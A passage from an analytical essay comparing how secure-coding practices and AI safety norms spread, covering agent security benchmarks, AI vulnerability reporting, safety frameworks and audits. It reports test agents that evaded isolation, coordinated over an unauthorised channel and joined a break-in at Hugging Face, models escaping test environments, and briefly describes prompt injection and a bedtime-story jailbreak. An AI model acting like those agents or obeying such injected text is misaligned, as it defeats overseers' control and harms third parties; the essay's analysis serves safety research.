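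Those models are now several generations old, but the overconfidence was in the people using them, so it may persist. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) studied 44 professional programmers doing security-related tasks with and without the assistant GitHub Copilot. None produced a fully secure solution either way. The researchers had told them that security would count, yet only a few considered it when they used Copilot, and most did not ask the tool for secure code. Many did not realise that their finished code was insecure.

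### Current agents, with and without a request

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (October 2026), Wu, Ge and colleagues tested six agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. For each task they removed the flawed code from a project, described what it had to do without mentioning security, and told the agent to write a replacement. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether the old flaw had come back. Depending on the agent, 74% to 91% of solutions worked, but no more than about a quarter of any agent's solutions were both working and secure.

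The researchers then repeated the test on four of the models with one extra sentence asking for code that was secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working and secure, no mention of security | With the one-sentence reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 25.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |
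| Kimi-K3 | 16.4% | not tested |

For three of the four models, the reminder made a large difference to security and the code worked about as often as before, but most solutions were still insecure.

These figures don't measure how often agents write insecure code in ordinary work. In every task, a human programmer had already made a mistake at the same spot, and the researchers favoured large projects and complicated fixes. Several of them work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was both tested and used to help write the test, though it ranked only third.

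The six models produced 118 working solutions to tasks that carried a risk of SQL injection, and only 28 were secure. The remedy is more than twenty years old and the models must have seen it many times, though some of these tasks may be harder than the textbook login page. The models did best on memory errors, and Wu and colleagues think this is because the necessary checks are part of writing the code carefully. Security was worst where it depended on a policy nobody had stated, such as which data to withhold from a user.

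Other tests give very different rates. *Broken by Default* (2026) found that security instructions cut the average vulnerability rate only from 64.8% to 60.8%, but it tested older models such as GPT-4o on just 50 requests. *SecureForge* (2026) found that more than 13% of the code from leading models was vulnerable even when the models were asked for secure code. Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws, reports that models write secure code on about 55% of tasks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models do so on at least 70%. The differences mostly reflect the choice of tasks, and nobody has a reliable figure for everyday programming.

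*SecureForge* is more useful as a test of whether default instructions can put a norm into practice. Its software automatically searched for better system prompts, and the best cut the rate of weaknesses by up to 48% without making the code work less often. The improvement also held for real users' requests, which the search had not used. A user of such a system would get safer code without knowing the instruction existed.

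### Agents copy the code around them

The existing code in a project also influences what agents write. Sun and colleagues chose 20 places in real C and C++ projects where programmers had once made a memory error, removed the code, and asked agents to write what was missing. They prepared two versions of each project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check.

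All five agents wrote secure code less often in the insecure version, by 35 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 91% in the secure version to 42% in the insecure one. A general reminder about security raised these rates to 100% and 68%, so it helped but did not stop the copying.

The agents often had the knowledge to do better. When the researchers asked three of them whether their flawed code contained any bugs, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. They rarely mentioned it unless asked. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the problem in 12% of its final messages about flawed code, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

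An AI developer could therefore have its agents review their own work by default. That would probably help, but the researchers asked only about code they knew to be flawed, so their results don't show how many false alarms a routine review would raise. Spotting a flaw is also easier than repairing it. *SecProbe* (2026) reports that no combination of model and software fully succeeded more than 30% of the time on 353 tasks that involved finding and repairing vulnerabilities.

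Whether copying makes new code safer depends on the existing code. In a company like Google, whose libraries accept only safe queries, an agent will find good examples everywhere. In an old product with hundreds of queries built by joining strings, it may well add another. Sun and colleagues fear a cycle in which each copied flaw becomes a model for the next, so that the least careful contributor sets the standard. The cycle is a reasonable prediction, but they tested only a single step of it.

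### Old flaws, found faster than maintainers can fix them

AI also checks code that people wrote years ago. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude, a model made by the AI developer Anthropic, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

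In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to a model that is especially good at finding vulnerabilities. The company also scans open-source software and publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the count for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
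|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The people who maintain these projects patched 532 flaws in just over five months, while 3,491 new reports arrived. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Some of the reports are too recent to expect a patch yet. But Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in all, so people may file many more reports after checking them.

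VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the subject. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the lower number covers only entries marked "fixed" on Anthropic's public list, while the higher one includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch.

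VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers preferred it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity. In late October curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because so many were arriving from all sources. longform.social quotes Anthropic admitting in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

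Zabierek and Lord observe that the defects AI is finding belong to the same classes that topped the lists 20 years ago. Of the 95 CVE records that Anthropic's November page lists, 65 are for memory errors such as buffer overflows and three are for SQL injection. The exact proportions are weak evidence about software in general, though. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains that AI finds memory errors most easily because they crash the program, which confirms the flaw with almost no effort. Anthropic's researchers concentrated on memory errors for a similar reason.

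More careful reporting would help maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Money would also help, as it did for OpenSSL. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security.

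But patching flaws one at a time doesn't prevent new flaws of the same kind. In SiliconANGLE's *Safer software construction counters AI-driven threats* (2026), Microsoft's David Weston argues that companies should spend the time AI saves their engineers on memory-safe languages and on mathematical proofs that code is free of certain errors. If AI makes rewriting old C and C++ code much cheaper, it weakens the best excuse for leaving that code alone.

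### Who sets the default

On an optimistic reading, a few AI developers can now do for most new code what Google did for Android. Even new programmers would get secure code from their first day. When Anthropic announced a security tool, it said its goal was a higher security baseline across the industry. The experiments with reminders and system prompts suggest that this approach could at least partly work.

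On a pessimistic reading, AI developers face the same incentives as other software makers, because their customers suffer the losses from a break-in. Wu and colleagues suspect that models neglect security partly because developers train them to pass tests of whether code works. Their results support this suspicion. They ran the agents with the standard instructions that ship with the products, and adding one sentence still raised three models' scores by 15 to 21 percentage points. Any of those companies could have added such a sentence already. They may have had a good reason not to, since a permanent reminder could make agents slower or too cautious on tasks where security doesn't matter. But the omission is so easy to correct that it looks a lot like a programmer's failure to use a parameterised query.

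Programmers may also check less of what they ship. Sun and colleagues state that human review is declining, and Glas and colleagues argue that the volume of AI-written code can overwhelm reviewers. Both claims are plausible, but neither paper measures the decline. If they are right, secure coding could become a default without ever having been a norm, because no colleague would read the code closely enough to object. That would matter less if a second model reviewed the code. In Wu and colleagues' test of six models, the best one solved 113 tasks securely, but at least one model did so on 198. All six failed on the other 252, so AI reviewers would share many blind spots.

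For now, the pessimistic reading describes the products better, though the optimistic one is right about what AI developers could do. Public benchmarks may narrow the gap between what the products do and what they could do by letting buyers compare models on security, which buyers of ordinary software can rarely do. A convenient measure of progress is how much a security reminder in the prompt raises a model's score. If AI developers build security into their defaults, scores without the reminder should rise until adding it makes hardly any difference.

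## How fast AI safety norms have spread so far

People want AI developers to write secure code, but also to test models for dangerous abilities before release, let outsiders check the results, and stop if the risks become too great. These practices are new enough that most of the steps in their spread have known dates. Twenty companies have promised governments that they will publish a safety policy, and more than half of them published one within about two years of the first such policy. There is much less evidence about the many thousands of other researchers and engineers who build or adapt AI systems, but it suggests slower progress.

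### Safety frameworks from 2023 to 2026

A safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. Much of it consists of if-then promises. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, gives an example. If a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the company will tighten its security, restrict what the released model does and monitor how people use it.

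METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the first was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR's first comparison of such policies, in August 2024, covered three.

By then governments had become involved. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which included a promise to publish a framework before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 METR counted 12 published frameworks among the 20 signatories. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that more than half of the 12 appeared in 2025. This rush around the deadline suggests that the promise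 to governments hurried companies along, although some may also have been copying the early adopters.

Eight signatories had not fully kept the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had no framework, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

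The signatories volunteered, so they are probably more willing than other companies to adopt safety norms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading AI developers, whether or not they signed any commitments, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Published framework | Grade for framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
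| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | No | F | F |

Five of the nine companies had a safety framework by June, and METR had already counted all five in December. None of the other four had adopted one in between. By June, Mistral and Z.ai were 16 months past the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. Adoption may have stalled at just over half.

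### What companies promise in them

Publishing a policy takes a company little effort, so the policy's contents matter. METR found that all 12 policies it reviewed describe protections for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set out abilities that would trigger stronger precautions, and eight give conditions for halting a model's development.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. All scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company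 would accept.

A two-year-old practice would be expected to score poorly by the standards of aviation, as Stelling and colleagues accept. But they also found that a company that matched its competitors' best practice on every point would score 51%, nearly three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. The best practices there would earn 75%, while the median company got 20%. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal without inventing anything. Governance also needs less new science than any other part of a framework, so technical difficulty is a poor reason for leaving it out.

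### Whether companies do what they promise

Some evidence suggests that the frameworks affect decisions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several AI developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a model had crossed a threshold. They applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, which is how the if-then promises should work.

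However, the same report describes external assessments of compliance as limited, partly because companies publish little and no standard audit exists. Unlike the BSIMM's assessors, the Future of Life Institute has to rely on public documents and a questionnaire, which four of the nine companies did not return. It cannot verify individual claims.

Companies kept some of their earlier voluntary promises better than others. *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research that found companies followed through most on marking AI-generated content and least on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Rogers's theory would predict this, because anyone can look for a watermark but few people can inspect a company's internal security. The difficulty of inspecting that security may also have made it look worse than it is.

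The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run trials on its flagship model to measure how much it would help people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Nearly all paid too little attention to models that their own staff were already using. OpenAI alone disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it said that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use within the company. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy to protect whistleblowers.

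Of the eight companies the index had also graded in winter 2025, one got a better overall grade in 2026, four got a worse one and three stayed the same. Two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, could explain part of the decline. The index also gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, though a careful company might reasonably decline to do either. The grades are therefore less informative than the specific gaps.

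### Laws that require a framework

Publishing a framework is no longer entirely voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to write, publish and follow one. Thirteen days before the law took effect, Anthropic became the first major company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws in New York and Illinois.

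The EU's AI Act puts duties on makers of general-purpose models. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires makers of the riskiest models to give regulators a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute observes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

These laws leave much of the content to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 lets AI developers design their own precautions and lets government check their claims. Such a law may give a company a reason to promise less, because it could be fined for breaking any promise it makes. The fines alone are too small to matter much. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum at $1 million per violation, while *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) puts Anthropic's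 value at $1.3 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November. But a company would also want to avoid the embarrassment of a public ruling that it had ignored its own safety policy.

### Retreats and restraint

AI companies have already dropped or weakened some of their most demanding promises. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Version 3.0, issued in February 2026, replaced this with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors were doing. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally. All four were among the eight companies that METR had found to have conditions for halting development.

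The companies reason that if one of them stops alone, it loses customers and staff, while a less careful competitor may release the dangerous model anyway. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support a pause if their rivals stopped too, on terms everyone could verify. The institute's reviewers reply that if each company relaxes its rules whenever a competitor does, standards will fall everywhere. They describe the danger fairly, but their argument does not show that pausing alone would have worked. It suggests that such promises need an outside authority to hold every company to them at once.

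It is also hard to tell whether a policy revision is a retreat or a sensible correction. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February 2026 onwards. Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that changes this quickly, but Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot judge a revision unless the company lists its changes and explains them.

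Less drastic forms of restraint have survived. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The decision must have been expensive, and it is better evidence of a working norm than any published policy. It was still far cheaper than an open-ended pause, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Leading developers seem willing to delay a release by weeks for safety, but have backed away from promises that could make them fall behind their competitors.

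### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The model that caused the harm had not yet been released. Weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had warned of roughly this problem when they criticised companies for neglecting the risks of models in internal use.

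The clearest change in practice since then was at Anthropic. In October, the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a specific precaution with an obvious downside for the company. But Anthropic was responding to its own incidents, so it isn't clear how much the break-in at Hugging Face contributed.

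Governments have mostly responded with promises and proposals. At the end of September, six companies signed an accord with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. In October the White House's AI task force told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents.

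The accord now gives the six companies until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors to monitor model safety. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). If the companies comply, outside auditing will go from almost unknown to normal among leading American developers within about three months. The quality of the audits will depend on how much the auditors can see and who chooses them. The institute found that outside testers of some models were already less independent because the developer paid them.

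All six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) already had safety frameworks. The accord therefore adds commitments for companies that had adopted the basic practice, without extending that practice to others. The same is true of the voluntary principles that Britain secured in December. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, and all five had also published frameworks.

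California wants to go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. It recommends that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It also proposes limits on AI that designs its own successors, which suggests that the break-in was only one of several worries. Companies do not yet have to follow these recommendations.

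Two days before that announcement, California sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state claims that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Unlike most software customers, the state has not accepted a licence that rules out such claims. The suit is weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether liability changes how companies run their tests.

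### Researchers and engineers

Far less is known about everyone else who works on AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew eight concepts, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Most of the experts were academics who had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
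|---|---|
| The alignment problem: how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: how people can supervise AI on work they cannot easily check | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence: the prediction that systems with different goals will seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Logistic regression, a basic statistical method | 2% |
| Markov random fields, a more specialised one | 41% |

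The survey's abstract reports that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. This contradicts the detailed results, in which 37% knew at least a little about it.

Actual knowledge was probably lower than the table suggests. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten replied, and those interested in the subject were presumably more likely to answer. About 9% of the sample worked on AI safety, many of them recruited through a fellowship in the field. The survey is nearly two years old, though, and incidents like the one at Hugging Face have since made the subject more visible.

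The respondents' concern about AI safety was well ahead of their knowledge of it. Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Similarly, far more of Ryan's programmers were interested in secure development than felt they knew much about it. In Field's survey, the least concerned people also knew the least about safety. Field infers that better explanations would help, but people who already worry about a risk are more likely to read about it.

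Whether people know these terms also doesn't show how carefully they work. An engineer can test a model carefully without having heard of instrumental convergence. Field's survey didn't cover how respondents do their work. However, 70% of the academics had at most heard of instrumental convergence, which suggests that students are unlikely to learn much about such ideas from them.

Published research gives a rough idea of how much attention AI safety receives. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) that safety made up about 2% of AI research from 2017 to 2022, although the number of safety papers was growing quickly. The estimate depends on what counts as safety research, and its data predate most of the recent concern about AI safety.

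In 2020 NeurIPS tried to create a norm by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. A year later the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist that asks, among other things, whether the paper discusses possible negative effects on society. Authors may answer no or say that the question does not apply. The conference quickly got thousands of researchers to write impact statements, but the requirement did not last long enough for this to become a habit.

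Documentation has lasted better. In 2018 researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short document that describes what a model is for, how well it works and where it fails. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face and found that most of the heavily downloaded models had one. Authors usually filled in the section on training but were much more likely to leave out those on limitations and evaluation, which matter most for safety. A count of model cards would therefore overstate how far the practice has spread, just as a count of safety frameworks does.

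### Intervals from proposal to majority

| Practice | First proposed | First adopter | Majority | Time from first adopter to majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | 2023 | Anthropic, September 2023 | 2025, with 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories | About 2 years |
| Promising to halt development if safeguards fall short | 2023 | Anthropic, September 2023 | Not reached; 8 of the 20 in December 2025, of which 4 have weakened the promise | None |
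| Hiring outside auditors | By August 2024, as an intention in early frameworks | No standard audit by early 2026 | Six companies have promised it by 31 December 2026 | Too early to say |
| Model cards | 2018 | Google, 2019 | By 2024, among heavily downloaded models | 5 years or less |
| Impact statements in NeurIPS papers | 2018 | All authors, 2020 | 2020, by rule | Immediate, but dropped after a year |

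Two years is very fast for software engineering, where the technologies Redwine and Riddle studied took an average of 17 years even to approach popularisation. But the fastest lasting norm in the table could be met with a document written by a few people at each of 12 companies. The norms that require a company to give something up or let outsiders in have spread more slowly or declined.

The intervals also depend on which companies one counts. Both the Seoul signatories and the nine companies in the index had reached a narrow majority by the end of 2025. A list of every company able to train a large model would give a lower share, perhaps not a majority.

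The starting date is also disputable. METR described the safety framework in 2023, but computer scientists have worried about the dangers of intelligent machines since Alan Turing's time. Counting from then gives a delay of about seventy years, though for most of that period there was no dangerous model to test.

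## Where the comparison between secure coding and AI safety holds and fails

Safety policies have spread among leading AI developers much faster than secure coding spread among programmers. Either secure coding is a poor precedent for AI safety, or AI developers have merely started with the easy part, which is adopting policies. Finding out which requires comparing what slowed secure coding with conditions in AI.

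### Three versions of the comparison

Comparisons between secure coding and AI safety draw on different similarities. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses the internet to warn against a late start. The internet's designers built an academic tool without thinking about security, and after decades of patches its protections are still incomplete and increasingly complicated. The paper cites an estimate that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. But Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect software's safety methods to work for machine learning, just as the methods for electromechanical equipment did not carry over to software. The internet example is a good reason to start early, but because it concerns design choices that are hard to reverse, it is not evidence that professional habits spread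 slowly.

The essay *Security Mindset* reports that the best predictor of an organisation's rate of security defects was support from its leaders, mainly through incentives. One employer threatened to sack any programmer who closed a security report without fixing the flaw. Most programmers never learned to think like an attacker, but a team's chances improved greatly once it had one or two "champions" who did. Similarly, the author expects the priorities of whichever organisation builds the first very powerful AI to matter most. The essay draws on one person's experience, but its finding about leaders agrees with the survey by Witschey and colleagues, in which bosses' expectations were among the best predictors of tool use.

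Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, points out in *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) that a civil engineer says "I design bridges" without adding that they don't fall down, and asks whether AI researchers could change how they define their field. In a later version of the talk, Russell (2019) puts it more bluntly: "It isn't 'AI safety,' it's AI". On this view, a norm has fully taken hold when nobody needs a separate name for it.

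In a 2020 conversation published by the Future of Life Institute, the psychologist Steven Pinker used Russell's line to reach the opposite conclusion. Pinker argued that if safety is already part of engineering, nobody needs to warn AI researchers against absurdly dangerous designs. Russell replied that a safety culture consists of people pointing out how a design could fail, as nuclear engineers do when they ask what would happen if molten sodium met water. Pinker conceded that he might have overestimated AI researchers' common sense, but still thought that scenarios of human extinction were too far-fetched to count as ordinary engineering. Secure coding is a problem for Pinker's argument because programming is also engineering, yet most of the freelancers in the password experiment left security out unless the client asked for it.

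### People and defaults

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so far fewer people need to adopt a norm about training or releasing them than needed to adopt secure coding. Such a norm should therefore spread faster, and the quick adoption of safety frameworks suggests that it can. But many more people build products on top of those models, and they are largely the same programmers who were slow to adopt secure coding. David C warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the NCSC, that even experienced web programmers do not have a good understanding of prompt injection, one of the main attacks on such products. Norms that depend on these programmers will probably spread no faster than secure coding did.

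A norm is also easier to abandon when few people or companies follow it. No single decision can end a habit that millions of programmers share, but four of the eight AI developers with conditions for halting development have already weakened them. OpenSSL's tiny team stopped using its code scanner for five years. But regulators and journalists can watch a few companies much more closely than a whole profession, so outsiders may find it easier to hold those companies to a rule.

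Defaults should also speed adoption, as they could for code that AI writes. *Security Mindset* gives a rough idea of their reach in ordinary software. After a decade of trying to fix security problems, its author looked for ways to make each type of mistake impossible, and found them for only about 80% of web vulnerabilities. Preventing programmers from managing memory directly, for example, eliminated buffer overflows from web applications. The author doubts that AI researchers would accept similar limits on their tools.

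Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, expected responsibility to move the other way, from makers to users, because customers would adapt models to their own needs. Each model would then have slightly different flaws, and no single patch would work for all of them. That was a reasonable prediction in 2022, but many people now use the same few models on the makers' own servers, where central fixes are easier. The prediction still fits models that people download and alter. In both cases, a default can spread a fix only after somebody has found it.

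### Fixes that do not exist yet

The biggest difference between AI safety and secure coding is that AI safety lacks known, easy fixes. Prompt injection, an attack on products that use a language model, looks a lot like SQL injection. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so.

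A parameterised query works because it separates commands from data. A language model has no similar separation, because it receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, whoever wrote each part. David C therefore thinks there may never be a complete fix, and recommends limiting the damage instead. Under one rule, a model that is reading a stranger's text gets no more power than the stranger has. The rule is easy to understand, but unlike parameterised queries, it makes products less useful, because an assistant that reads incoming email could no longer act freely on what it read.

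Other fixes for machine learning have had serious drawbacks and solved only part of the problem. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to make image-recognition systems resist tiny, deliberate changes to a picture. The winner's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 79% to 62%, its training used more than a billion extra images, and the attacks still worked more than half the time. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini said in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, that more than 9,000 papers in ten years had made very limited progress on this problem. He broke one defence, from a top security conference, by changing a single character of the test code, which cut the system's accuracy from 92% to 5%.

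Carlini's example is worrying because image recognition is the easy case. Researchers can state exactly what they want from the system, and Carlini can check a new defence in about two days. Nobody could do the same for a language model at the time of the talk, when GPT-4 was the leading example. People have little basis for expecting a precaution of one another if they cannot tell whether it works.

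The comparison fails for prompt injection and for giving models reliable goals, because nobody can be slow to adopt a solution that doesn't exist. It is still useful for outside audits, internal audits, incident reports and tests for dangerous abilities. Companies know how to do all of these to some standard, and many do much less than their best competitor.

Secure coding also had a research phase. *Security Mindset* says that the industry tried many wrong ways to stop cross-site scripting before people understood the right one. For AI safety problems still in that phase, people have to find a fix before it can spread, so the total delay should be longer than it was for SQL injection. Spreading the fix could still be quick if a few companies can build it into their models.

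David C's history of SQL injection is more encouraging about what happens once a fix exists. In that account, attacks peaked around 2010, a decade of break-ins then led to better defaults, and SQL injection became rare in websites. This could be consistent with SQL injection ranking second on MITRE's 2025 list, because MITRE counts reported flaws in all kinds of products, including obscure ones, and a flaw can be common in those reports but rare among the websites people visit. David C gives no figures, though, so the claim that SQL injection became rare is an expert's impression.

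### Visible failures and attackers' feedback

People demand precautions more readily when they can see the harm. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) contrasts computing with fields such as civil engineering, where everybody understands that failures could kill people. Computer failures tend to cause only vague unease, so companies have little incentive to improve.

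Some AI failures are much easier to see than an SQL injection hole. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell argued that makers of household robots would have a huge economic incentive to get the robots' values right, because customers would stop buying them after one or two had cooked the cat. Norms against such visible failures should spread faster than secure coding did.

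Many dangerous failures do not show up in normal use, however. Carlini observes that a model can seem safe because it refuses a crude request for dangerous instructions, yet give them to someone who asks for them as a bedtime story. A buyer who tries a few questions learns little about the worst case. *Escaping the Quicksand* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary software, which makers can test well enough to sell but not well enough to withstand attack. Precautions against hidden failures, like parameterised queries, have no visible benefit in normal use, so there is no reason to expect them to spread faster than parameterised queries did.

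Attackers have at least given software makers constant feedback. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) describes security measures and threats as evolving in response to each other. AI developers get similar feedback about misuse, because users keep trying to get around their safeguards. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitting that the company's hired testers cannot find every flaw that users find after release. On misuse, AI developers should therefore learn at least as quickly as software makers did.

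Feedback is scarcer when the danger is a model that pursues the wrong goal. *Security Mindset* warns that researchers may not get several real examples of each type of failure, because the first serious one could be fatal. Russell was more hopeful and expected early warnings, which has been right so far, since the break-in at Hugging Face was a clear warning and far from a catastrophe. But the failures of today's models may be a poor guide to those of more capable ones. Norms against the most severe risks will probably have less evidence behind them than secure coding had, which should slow their spread.

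### Who bears the harm, and commercial pressure

Most of the harm from insecure software falls on people other than its maker, and the same is true of AI. This similarity suggests AI safety norms will spread about as slowly, unless the law changes who pays for the harm. Such a law would not help in an extreme catastrophe, because a company cannot compensate the dead and might no longer exist to be sued. The company's executives would be among the victims, so they have a personal reason to be careful that the managers of a hacked retailer lack. That reason is weaker if they believe a competitor would build the same system anyway.

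Russell's story about the Pentium, a computer chip made by Intel, shows how much the cost of a mistake can matter. Billions of test calculations missed an error in the chip's arithmetic that a mathematical proof of correctness would have caught. Russell says the error helped make such proofs more acceptable in chip design, while software makers, especially American ones, still resisted them. A likely reason is that a maker can patch software after selling it but has to replace a faulty chip. Makers can also patch AI models that run on their own servers. Models that people have downloaded are as hard to recall as chips, but their makers do not have to pay for replacements.

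Commercial pressure can also overcome a norm that is already strong. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Boeing, which made unsafe design choices in its 737 MAX airliner to keep up with competitors. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. This happened even though aviation has strict regulators, visible failures and a long tradition of safety.

Competition should speed up AI safety norms that make products more reliable, because customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files. Secure coding seldom had that advantage. But competition slows down norms that require a company to delay a release or stop development, and the companies' retreat from promises to pause is strong evidence of this.

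### The dispute over the security mindset

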